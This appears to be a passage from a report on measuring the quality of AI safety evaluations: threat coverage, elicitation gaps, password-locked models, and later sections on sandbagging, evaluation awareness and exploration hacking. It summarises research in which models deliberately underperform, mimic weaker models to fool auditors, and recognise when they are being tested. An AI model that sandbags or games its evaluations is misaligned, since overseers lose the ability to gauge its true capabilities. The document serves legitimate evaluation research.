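A well-qualified team can still spend all its time on one kind of danger. If all 400 of Birch's tasks involved hacking, the company would learn nothing from Birch's 1,920 hours and 20,000 rollouts about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Coverage, the share of the listed threats that evaluators tested at a stated depth, is meant to show such gaps.

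### From a list of threats to a percentage

Evaluators can produce the figure as follows.

1. List the threat models. A threat model is a stated account of who could cause which harm with a model, and by what steps. "A gang uses the model to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom" is specific enough to test, but "cybercrime" isn't.
2. Break each threat into steps. The gang has to find a weakness in the hospital's network, get in, spread to the machines that hold the records, avoid detection and encrypt the files.
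3. Match tests to steps. A practice network might cover the first three and leave two with no test.
4. Grade the depth of each test.
5. Publish the share of threats tested at each depth, along with the list.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, offers a reasonable starting point for the grades in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The taxonomy distinguishes benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), red teaming, and controlled trials, in which one group attempts a risky task with the model's help and another without it. A simple scale might give 1 for written questions, 2 for realistic tasks with serious elicitation, and 3 for a whole attack from start to finish or a controlled trial. The grade should also depend on how well the test was done, because a careless trial can reveal less than a good benchmark.

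Averaging over the steps would be a mistake. If the gang needs the model's help to spread through the network, and thorough testing shows that the model can't provide it, that one result counts for more than light tests of all five steps. But this holds only if the gang can't get around that step. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that a model's failure on such a test is poor evidence of safety if there is an unanticipated route to the same harm.

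If a developer lists 20 threats and tests 16, its coverage is 80 percent. The four it skipped may be the hardest to test and the most dangerous. If they account for 60 percent of the estimated risk, coverage weighted by risk is only 40 percent. The developer can also raise the unweighted figure by splitting a threat it tested, such as "attacks on hospitals", into "attacks on public hospitals" and "attacks on private hospitals".

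| How the developer counts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 threats | 80% |
| Each tested threat split in two (32 of 36) | 89% |
| The four untested threats also merged into one (32 of 33) | 97% |
| The original 20, weighted by estimated risk | 40% |

The developer ran the same tests in every row. Splitting a threat doesn't change weighted coverage if the halves share the original weight, but the result still depends on how the weights are chosen. A developer that put the four untested threats at 10 percent of the risk would report 90 percent coverage. There is no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate weights, so the developer has to use judgement, and it has an interest in judging the threats it skipped to be unimportant. It could ask several outside experts for weights and publish the coverage under each set, since a range of 40 to 90 percent would be more informative than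 an average of 65 percent.

Accounting for the depth of testing can lower the figure further. If threats tested only with written questions get half credit, and they make up half of the tested risk, the 40 percent becomes 30 percent.

### What public benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) matched 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks to the EU Code of Practice's list of 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that bear on large-scale risks. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the questions, and the team checked its labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597.

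About 105,000 questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 56,000 tested for discriminatory bias. Only 31 were about offensive hacking, 17 were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 were about autonomy. Five categories had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with them. Coverage of the Code's list therefore depends on how many questions a category must have to count as covered.

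| Minimum number of questions | Categories covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| 100 | 12 of 22 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 6 of 22 | 27% |

Even the last row overstates what was tested. One of its six categories, the ability to handle images, sound and other media, has 9,502 questions, but most of them are pure text. For example, a geometry question that describes a diagram in words counted as a test of vision.

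Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four main risks. They reported that 88.2 percent of all the questions covered harmful manipulation, 1.7 percent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8 percent cyber offence and 0.4 percent loss of control. These shares don't measure how much of each risk the benchmarks test. Nearly all of the 88.2 percent comes from treating questions about made-up facts and bias as evidence about manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 percent, tested persuasion or deception itself. The Code doesn't assign capabilities to risks, so the team had to, and another team could have produced a very different figure from the same labels.

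The check was also weaker for the nearly empty categories than for the full ones. With 31 hacking questions in almost 195,000, a sample of 597 would contain 0.1 of them on average, so the check provides very little evidence of whether Gemini can identify them. The gaps are still believable, because most of the six benchmarks are exams in general knowledge, reasoning or common sense. The study shows that these benchmarks alone can't support a claim of broad coverage. It doesn't show that developers left the threats untested, because it excluded their confidential tests.

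The more recent *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) chose its benchmarks to fit the four risks. Because the legal categories are broad and each benchmark is narrow, it linked 19 benchmarks to particular harms, and those harms to the risks. It tested 18 models on 1,188 items. Every risk has some tests, so coverage at that level is 100 percent, but the team acknowledges that coverage is uneven and that some harms may be missing. Of the 12,039 answers that both AI graders scored, 55 percent concerned manipulation and less than 5 percent loss of control. These figures exclude answers marked by a fixed rule.

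The project also shows how much the depth of testing can matter. The team reworded each item in several ways and placed it in a realistic working scenario. Using each item's worst result instead of the average lowered the models' safety scores by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. The rest is behaviour that a test with one wording could easily miss. Only 10 of 21 surveyed users of the project's dashboard reported understanding what the score does not represent.

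### Defending the list

Coverage of a threat list doesn't measure threats missing from the list. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers should have to state and defend the assumption of comprehensive threat modelling, that they have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. Developers already rely on this assumption when they list the dangers, design a test for each, try to get the model to pass, and treat its failure as a sign of safety. This reasoning breaks down if the model could cause harm in a way that nobody listed.

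How well a developer can defend the assumption depends on who would do the harm. For misuse by people, evaluators need to find every route that malicious people would find. That may be possible with enough help from specialists, though it is harder against a well-funded state. A model acting on its own is harder still to cover because it may notice routes that no human would. Barnett and Thiergart think it isn't feasible to justify the assumption for future autonomous systems.

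They want developers to publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, leaving out anything that would give attackers ideas, and they want outside experts to review them. They think development should stop if the reasons are inadequate. Given their beliefs about autonomous systems, a regulator that applied this rule strictly would probably have to halt frontier development, which many people who want better testing would not support. But the disclosure is useful even without that penalty, because a few pages on how the developer drew up its list, whom it consulted and which threats it rejected would help outsiders judge the denominator.

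### Tests that thin out as the danger grows

A list can include every threat and still have tests for only the milder forms of each. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a formal model of this problem. It places all tests on one scale according to the severity of the danger they can detect. Each point u on the scale has a sensitivity r(u), the rate at which tests there detect a danger that is really present. If an AI model has passed a danger threshold y* and reached level y, the chance that no test has revealed the crossing is

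exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

The chance of a miss falls as the total sensitivity between the threshold and the AI model's true level grows. Take a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. If the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, the tests miss an AI model at level 10 with probability e^(−0.5 × 5), or 8 percent. Now suppose the evaluators can't run enough hard tests, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of a miss rises to e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 41 percent. Making the tests below level 6 four times as sensitive brings it back to 9 percent, but only because some of those tests cover levels 5 to 6, which are above the threshold. If the threshold is at 8, the chance of a miss is 82 percent however good the tests below level 6 are.

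A plain coverage figure would count this threat as tested in every case, so developers should also state the most severe version they tested. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between hard tests and tests near the model's current level, because evaluators who run only the hard ones won't see the danger approaching. They also expect competition to cut investment in the hard tests first. The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivities are difficult to infer from real evaluations. Real threats also don't fall neatly on one scale.

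### Code coverage and the bugs it finds

Software engineers have much longer experience with coverage. Code coverage is the share of a program's code that its tests run. A test can't find a bug in code it never runs, and it can miss bugs in code it does run.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random sets of tests from those written for five large Java programs. They planted small artificial faults in the programs and counted how many each set caught. Sets with higher coverage caught more, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. But larger sets tend to cover more code and catch more faults. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was always lower. For one program it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero, and for another from 0.94 to between 0.46 and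 0.85.

They concluded that low coverage helps find poorly tested code, but that high coverage doesn't show that the tests are good, so nobody should use a fixed percentage as a target. Stricter definitions of coverage hardly helped. One was close to the definition in an American aviation standard for the most critical flight software, and they suggested the standard may raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

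Six years later, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which Holmes co-wrote, disputed the method. Coverage and the number of tests rise together so closely that holding one fixed is bound to weaken the other's correlation with bugs found. The number of tests is also a poor measure because programmers can split or merge tests at will, much as a developer can split or merge threats. Using 231 real bugs, the team found that tests chosen to increase coverage did better than the same number chosen at random. But test sets that were cut down while keeping full coverage lost much of their ability to find bugs.

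Coverage helps evaluators decide what to test next, but high coverage is a bad reason to stop testing. An AI developer required to reach 90 percent coverage could keep one test for each threat it needed to meet that target, drop its other tests, and comply while learning much less.

### Catalogues of attack techniques

Computer security teams have a closer equivalent to a list of threats in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that hackers have used in real attacks. Companies use it to judge products that watch for intruders. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues found at least 19 vendors that used it in their advertising. The three commercial products they studied had detection rules for 48 to 55 percent of the 191 techniques in ATT&CK. Without the rules for low and medium risks, which security teams are less likely to prioritise,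 coverage was 25 to 26 percent.

Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the three products. If the products' gaps were unrelated, only about 21 techniques would have been missing from all three. Some of the shared gaps are justified, because certain attacks take place on systems these products can't monitor, and for others any rule would set off too many false alarms. A law requiring full coverage would push vendors to write rules that don't work.

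The labels were also inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues examined 37 specific threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two products named. Different products sometimes detected the same behaviour but labelled it as different techniques, and often the labels were equally justifiable. Two products can therefore catch the same attacks but report different coverage.

Coverage is even lower in practice. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports that companies' detection systems covered 21 percent of the catalogue on average, and that 13 percent of their rules could never trigger because of faults such as misconfigured data sources. The configuration error at Birch could similarly let the company list hacking as a tested threat even though none of its agents could save a file.

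### Estimating what nobody has seen

The failures found in testing can give some idea of how much is missing from a catalogue, which the catalogue alone can't show. The Good–Turing estimate, which earlier helped decide whether Birch should recruit more testers, also applies to kinds of failure. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) traces the estimate to efforts to break German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War.

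The estimate treats each session in a sample as if it had come last. That session would have shown a new kind of failure only if no other session showed the same kind. The share of sessions with such one-off failures therefore estimates the chance that the next session will show a new kind.

Suppose Birch picks 1,000 sessions at random from a trial in which its staff use the model for ordinary work. Readers find 14 kinds of failure, six of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next session will show an unseen kind is 6/1,000, or 0.6 percent. At a million sessions a day after release, that rate would mean about 6,000 sessions a day with a kind of failure not seen in the sample.

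A sample of 1,000 leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit,

one-off kinds / t + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / t),

where t is the number of sessions and δ is the accepted chance that the true figure is above the limit. With δ at 5 percent, the second term adds 16 percentage points, so Birch could guarantee only that the figure is below about 17 percent. Reducing the addition to one point would take about 255,000 sessions. The formula is very cautious because it has to hold however the failures are distributed, and the truth is probably much closer to 0.6 percent.

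The limit also holds only if Birch fixes the number of sessions in advance. Otherwise, a developer could check the estimate after every session and stop when the estimate looked best. Correcting for 1,000 such checks raises the addition from 16 points to 26.

Several other assumptions matter more than the arithmetic. The sessions must be independent and come from the same mix of uses the model will meet later, but attackers look for uses the evaluators didn't try. Readers must notice the failures. If a model hides its misbehaviour well, they will find few one-off kinds and the estimate will be too low. They must also sort failures consistently. If Birch merged "deletes its logs" and "edits its logs" into "tampers with records", two one-off kinds would become one kind seen twice, and the estimate would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 percent. Finally, the estimate measures how often new failures will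 occur but not how bad they will be, so a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million sessions hardly affects it.

The estimate is still useful for deciding where to look. The 2011 paper uses it to choose which of several sources to consult next. Evaluators could likewise calculate it for each kind of use and spend more time wherever new failures are still appearing quickly.

### Raising coverage without learning more

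Minimal tests of every threat can make a superficial evaluation look better than a thorough one. Alder could assign ten of its 200 tasks to each of 20 threats and report 100 percent coverage for 32 hours of work. If Birch spent its 1,920 hours on five of those threats, it would report 25 percent. To expose this, the table of threats should give the depth, number of rollouts and hours for each threat.

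A short list can have the same effect, because a developer doesn't have to test a threat it never writes down. Readers can look for missing threats by comparing the list with the one for the previous model and with other developers' lists. This is easier if each threat keeps the same number from year to year, which also shows when a developer has split one threat into several or merged several into one.

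Stretching a test to cover several threats is harder to spot, because the test is real. For example, the questions about made-up facts were counted as evidence on manipulation. An auditor can ask which step of the threat a test examines and what result would have raised concern. A test shouldn't count if no result would have raised concern.

Developers can also declare the hardest categories out of scope. In the example with 20 threats, leaving out the four untested ones raises coverage from 80 to 100 percent. These threats should stay in the denominator, marked as untested, even when there is a good reason not to test them. Nobody should grow a dangerous virus to find out whether a model's instructions work, for example, but the lack of a test isn't evidence that the risk is low.

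### When someone else draws up the list

Most of this padding depends on the developer controlling the list. A regulator or standards body could instead write the list, set the weights and the minimum depth, and fix all three before testing starts. The developer could then propose additions but not remove or split entries. Different developers' figures would also become comparable because they would share a denominator.

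The drawback of an official list is that everyone may miss the same new threats. The list takes time to agree on and starts to go out of date once it is published. Developers judged by it have less reason to look beyond it, and the threats they miss would overlap even more than those missed by the three security products. Developers can also see from a public list which tests to train their models for. An auditor can counter that by keeping some test tasks secret, but this doesn't help with a threat that nobody on the committee thought of.

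Developers can reduce this drawback by reserving some effort for open-ended testing outside the list. They would report it separately, with the hours spent, the new threats found and the ones later added to the list. If a year passes without additions, the hours help readers judge whether the list is nearly complete or nobody looked. If Birch set aside a tenth of its time for open-ended testing, those 192 hours would add nothing to its coverage, so a manager judged only on coverage would probably cut them first.

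## Estimating how much capability the tests missed

Evaluators can test a threat at length and still see much less than the model can do, because their prompts or tools were poor. The elicitation gap measures that shortfall. For a given model, set of tasks and limit on resources, it is

gap = score under the strongest feasible elicitation − score the evaluators obtained.

Changing any of the three conditions changes the gap. A model might have almost no gap on exam questions and a large one on break-ins. A criminal with a rented account can't try as many things as a state that has stolen the weights. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation setup is really a claim about a testing configuration.

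### Choosing a reference effort

Nobody observes the first term of the formula. Evaluators know only what the best effort so far has achieved, so every estimate is relative to some reference effort.

Suppose Birch's model succeeds at 30 percent of its hacking tasks in the first round of tests. With moderate effort (a week spent improving prompts and tools), the score rises to 42 percent. With heavy effort (two months of work, including fine-tuning the model on similar tasks), it rises to 55 percent.

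| Reference effort | Score reached | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first tests | 30% | 0 points |
| Moderate | 42% | 12 points |
| Heavy | 55% | 25 points |

Both 12 and 25 points are lower bounds, apart from chance variation in the scores, because a better effort might have found more. The only certain upper bound is 70 points, the distance from 30 percent to a perfect score. If Birch had promised stronger safeguards at 50 percent, whether it owed them would depend on the choice of reference, since adding 12 points gives 42 percent and adding 25 gives 55 percent.

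After the heavy effort, Birch should report 55 percent as the model's score. The model may be capable of more than that, but nobody has measured how much more. If Birch reported a gap of zero, that would only mean it had run out of methods it was willing to try.

"Feasible" is vague too, since fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it could already do. In *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a May 2024 post, the company wrote that it could not guarantee that its tests elicited every relevant capability, and that it saw no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. The distinction matters less for a safety test if a thief with the weights could add the ability in a few days of cheap training, because the danger is then the same whether the ability was hidden or new.

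AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* suggests setting the reference point by modelling particular attackers, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing power. A developer could report one gap for a lone criminal using the public product and another for a state that has the model's weights. AISI also cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have, though this doesn't convert into points on any particular test.

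### Adding prompts, tools and compute step by step

The most direct way to estimate the missed capability is to improve an agent one step at a time and record each gain. In 2024 METR did this with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or answering a hard science question using a browser.

A simple agent built on the raw GPT-4 model succeeded 5 percent of the time. The same agent succeeded 30 percent of the time with the version OpenAI released in June 2023, which had gone through post-training (the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant). METR then changed the prompt format and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also had the agent propose eight actions at every step and take the one rated highest by another model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. Together, these changes raised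 the success rate to 38 percent.

OpenAI's post-training added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent, and METR's own work added 8 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a competently trained model dramatically more capable, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of about 6 points either way, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could have been anything from about zero to 16 points, which is weak evidence of a small gap. METR said the gain may have been exaggerated because it had chosen the tasks partly by where it expected agents like these to differ. It also said the gain may have been understated, because the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, for which OpenAI might have left more easy improvements, and because METR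 could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service.

Two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. An evaluator who tried only those two would have blamed the model for the programs' faults.

These models are long out of date and their numbers don't carry over to current ones, but the study design still applies. It holds the model and tasks fixed, changes the elicitation, and reports each gain with its margin of error. AISI's protocol adds a pilot study, a check that no test answers have leaked into the training material, and a record of both failed and successful techniques. The failures are essential for estimating how much capability the tests missed, because a score that stayed flat through twelve documented attempts to raise it is much better evidence of the model's limit than a score nobody tried to raise.

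### Reading the failures, then asking another team

Evaluators can estimate how much capability a moderate effort would add without making the full effort. METR's 2024 guidelines recommend reading the failed runs and sorting them by cause. Some failures are spurious, such as a refusal, a prompt that cut off the instructions, or an agent that submitted unchecked work with most of its token budget left. Others are real, such as confusion about a difficult concept. Trade-offs fall in between, because a fix for one task would harm another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

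Evaluators then repair the spurious failures and run the tasks again, or count them as successes. Birch's 30 percent was 120 successes in 400 tasks. If readers find that 48 of the 280 failures were refusals or tool faults, counting those as successes gives 168, or 42 percent. This is a cautious overestimate, because some of the 48 would have failed later for other reasons. METR called its categories informed guesses, and it had not yet tried the whole procedure in a full evaluation.

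The guidelines also ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally to let another team test that claim by trying. If Birch states that nobody could add more than 5 points and outsiders add 13 in two weeks, readers learn something about both the model and Birch's judgement. The result depends on the second team's time and access. Outsiders who are given Birch's tools may miss the same improvements Birch did, while those who start from nothing may spend both weeks rebuilding what Birch already had.

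After a model is released, its many users can find capabilities that the tests missed. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) acknowledged that METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. This evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release, and people who use a model for crime seldom publish their results.

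### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Researchers can check elicitation methods on models whose full ability they know. They train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They use the score with the password as the first term of the formula, which normally can't be observed, and measure how much of that score each method recovers without the password. If the model scores 20 percent without the password, 60 percent with it, and 50 percent with better prompts but no password, the prompts have recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points.

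In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared techniques in this way. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting techniques such as including a few worked examples or writing the start of the model's answer recovered the hidden ability. Combining techniques helped. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs, did not work.

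The team also hid abilities more firmly with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce the hidden material. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning on the tasks and anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to stop declining requests, could recover the hidden abilities. An evaluator who could only prompt the model would have seen scores level off well below its real ability, and could easily have taken that for the model's limit. The team recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

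A later experiment supports fine-tuning but not anti-refusal training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned locked models on a single correct demonstration from the test being run, which restored full performance in every model. Anti-refusal training failed, as did demonstrations from other tests. A stronger model supplied the correct demonstration, but the developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use, and may not want anyone to write out a correct answer to a dangerous biology task.

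Taylor's team warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform strategically. A method that fails on a password-locked model is therefore a poor choice, but success doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a real case.

### Extrapolating from past gains

If Birch's moderate effort took 40 hours and its heavy effort 400, ten times the work added 13 points to the score. If that trend continued, 4,000 hours would bring the score to 68 percent. But a straight line fits any two scores, so Birch would need scores from several stages of the work to know whether the trend was real. Even a good trend covers only one style of elicitation. In METR's experiment, the raw GPT-4 model scored 5 percent, and training raised the score to 30 percent. Someone adjusting prompts for the raw model would hardly have predicted that jump.

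A forecast can also be a probability. In 2024, Anthropic's teams informally estimated how likely Claude 3 Opus was to cross certain warning lines after three more months of elicitation, with no further pretraining. They put the chance at roughly 30 percent for a line on autonomy, 30 percent for at least one of the lines on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5 percent for those on hacking. This is more useful than a number of points because it specifies the amount of extra work and what would follow from it. If a developer published such forecasts for every model and then did the extra work on some of them, readers could use that record to judge the next forecast.

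### How developers describe their own gaps

Recent disclosures mostly describe elicitation problems in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) states that the company lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage capabilities. One test of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, measured whether the model could choose the best moments for rare harmful acts. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's own account, reports that elicitation on this test was weak enough to undermine Anthropic's confidence in the result, and that the company had no alternative test.

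Anthropic did much of its biology testing of Claude Fable 5.1 on a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests. According to the model's September 2026 card, this version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but the card doesn't give the fraction or the score without those failures. Expert testers also complained of guessed figures and overconfident plans, which Anthropic thinks may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version, so removing refusals can reduce one source of underestimation while adding another.

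The card also shows that differences of a few points can be noise. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59 to 55 percent and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful. A claim that elicitation missed only 3 points on such a test would therefore mean very little.

Anthropic tested stealth more thoroughly. It searched automatically for the prompts that best helped a model complete a harmful side task unnoticed, tried every prompt on every model, and reported each model's highest score.

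Some estimates rely on staff opinion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an employee survey on whether modest improvements in tools over three months could let Claude Opus 4.6 do an entry-level researcher's job. METR, which reviewed the report, wanted it to make clear that one respondent had never directly put the chance below 50 percent. People who use a model every day are well placed to judge it, but reports that use such surveys need to publish the spread of answers and note any that are missing.

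### The dispute over Anthropic's 2024 claim

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for which dangerous abilities require stronger safeguards. It found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which evaluators take several answers and keep the best. The company still believed that "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low".

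*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post published in response, rejected that claim. It cited the missing techniques and the company's report on Claude 3 Opus, in which Anthropic said it expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy agreed that there had been significant under-elicitation. But the employee replied that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across, which the critic had already accepted.

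Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said, more mildly, that standard techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance, and that the shortfall posed minimal risk because the models were still far enough from the thresholds.

Both sides could therefore agree about the danger while disagreeing about the gap. A model 50 points below a threshold would stay below it even if the tests missed 20 points of capability, but a gap of 3 points would put a model that scored 2 points below over the threshold. The company defended itself by citing the distance from the threshold, but its original sentence was about elicitation, and the critic was right about that. The informal forecasts for Claude 3 Opus don't settle the matter, because Anthropic deliberately sets its warning lines below the real thresholds. A table showing each threshold alongside the scores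 with and without the missing techniques would have ended the argument about "slightly" and "significant".

### Why doing less produces a better figure

Developers pad hours, runs and headcounts by adding useless work, but they can shrink a reported elicitation gap by skipping work, which takes less effort and looks innocent.

The simplest way to game this estimate is to use a weak reference. A developer can compare its score with what last year's prompts achieve and report that the tests missed nothing. It can also stop improving the agent early. If the last three changes added 4 points each, the work was far from finished, but the final score alone won't show that. A log of every change, with its date, the hours it took and the score afterwards, reveals both problems.

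A developer may also count only the methods it has tried. The gap is then always zero, because the reported score is already the best result from those methods. The remedy is to list the known methods it didn't try and explain why. If it didn't fine-tune the model, that would be a significant entry, given the experiments with locked models.

The choice of tasks can also hide a gap. A model that scores 96 percent can't have a gap of more than 4 points, however poor the elicitation. With few tasks, even a large gap can be statistically insignificant. Suppose a developer runs 20 tasks once each and scores 30 percent with light elicitation and 55 percent with heavy elicitation. The margin of error on the difference is about 30 points, so the developer could truthfully report no significant gain from heavy elicitation. Reports should give the range of gaps consistent with the data, here from below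 zero to about 55 points.

METR's guidelines add a check on discarded runs. Evaluators need some freedom to exclude or repeat runs that crashed, but this is meant to remove spurious failures, so it should not lower the total score. If the score falls significantly, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

A rule that penalises large gaps would make this worse, because it would also penalise looking for them. Suppose the law allowed a gap of at most 10 points. Alder, which never tried to improve on its first score, would report a gap of zero and comply. Birch would report 25 and break the law, even though it knows far more about its model than Alder does. Birch would then have good reason to stop its evaluators after the first week next time.

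A safety margin gives a better incentive. METR has proposed adding one to test scores to allow for later improvements in elicitation. A regulator could make the margin large by default and reduce it for developers that search hard for missed capability and find little. Say the threshold for stronger safeguards is 50 percent, the default margin is 25 points, and Alder's model scores 30. With the margin, the model counts as 55, so Alder needs the safeguards. If a serious search raises the score only to 34 and the regulator then cuts the margin to 10 points, the model counts as 44 and Alder doesn't need them. This gives Alder a reason to search, but also a reason to search badly, since a weak search also finds little. Someone other than Alder should therefore choose the team that makes the final attempt, and that team should earn more for finding more.

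### When the model holds back

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gives it a reason to sandbag if it has learned to associate high scores with restrictions or retraining. Developers can also cause sandbagging, on purpose or through training that hides a dangerous ability without removing it.

Models can underperform on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) measured models' normal scores on an exam and then told them what score to aim for. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible. This shows an ability to underperform rather than an inclination to, since the models were following instructions. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes a little closer to testing inclination. It used adversarial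 prompts to make models more aware of being tested, and they then underperformed more. The exception was programming, where models said in their reasoning that they intended to sandbag but still wrote correct code. Tests that require working code may therefore be harder to sandbag than multiple-choice questions.

Evaluation awareness is common in current models and often unspoken. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant rates of it in Claude Mythos 5, and found that awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. For the September model, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. An early version of the model behaved well in one long simulated conversation with a lonely, dependent user, and its replies never mentioned a test, but the tool's translations described the conversation as a graded exercise. Good behaviour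 in such a test is weaker evidence of how the model treats real users, and repeating the same conversation wouldn't make that evidence stronger.

Anthropic also checked the September model for sandbagging by having another model score 500 random transcripts from biology tests and 300 from hacking tests. None scored above 1 out of 10. If the scoring model catches every case of sandbagging, the 500 biology scores put the rate in those tests below about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If it catches only one case in ten, the limit is about 6 percent.

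The second assumption may be closer to the truth for a model that hides its capability well. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, three or four evaluators had 160 person-hours to find which of five models were sandbagging, using transcripts, prompts and probes (detectors trained on a model's internal activity). They classified one model correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, still worse than guessing. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their transcripts looked like those of a model that lacked the capability. Probes did better than reading transcripts, but harmless quirks such as double negatives triggered them. Probes also work less well on some models than others and struggle with unfamiliar kinds of deception, according to the research review in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural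 interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

Psychologists have a simpler test for detecting faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 10 or fewer is about one in 7,000, so such a score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions on the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. The test would miss a model that always picks the third option, because it scores close to 25. It would also miss a model that imitates a mediocre student.

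More effort of the same kind does little against sandbagging. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a hacking test, 20,000 rollouts give a very precise estimate of the wrong number, and a larger token budget produces a flat capability curve that looks like a true limit. Fine-tuning, a different kind of effort, restored the missing performance in Taylor's experiment. It was an unreliable detector of sandbagging because it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, but those gains are still useful for measuring capability, whatever the reason for the lower scores.

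Even training might fail against a sufficiently aware model. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so it can't strengthen a successful approach that the model never tries. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies this in simulated biosecurity tests. Supervised training on demonstrations doesn't depend on the model finding the answer itself, so it may be harder to resist.

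Developers should therefore report the type of each elicitation method as well as the points it added. If all 25 of Birch's extra points came from better prompts and tools, a reader would still not know whether the model had been holding back. One fine-tuning run on correct demonstrations would be better evidence on that than two more months of work on the prompts.

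## Checking whether the tests would have caught a known problem

Besides counting hours, tokens and staff or estimating the elicitation gap, a developer can measure how likely its tests were to find a problem if there had been one. If evaluators catch nine in ten models that somebody has secretly made dangerous, a clean result on a new model is reassuring, whether it took them two hours or two hundred. The same result is very weak evidence of safety if they catch only one in ten.

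### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this idea as a formula. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial of a test procedure finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so in a safe one. q₀ is seldom zero, because graders raise false alarms and because "safe" may only mean that harm is acceptably rare.

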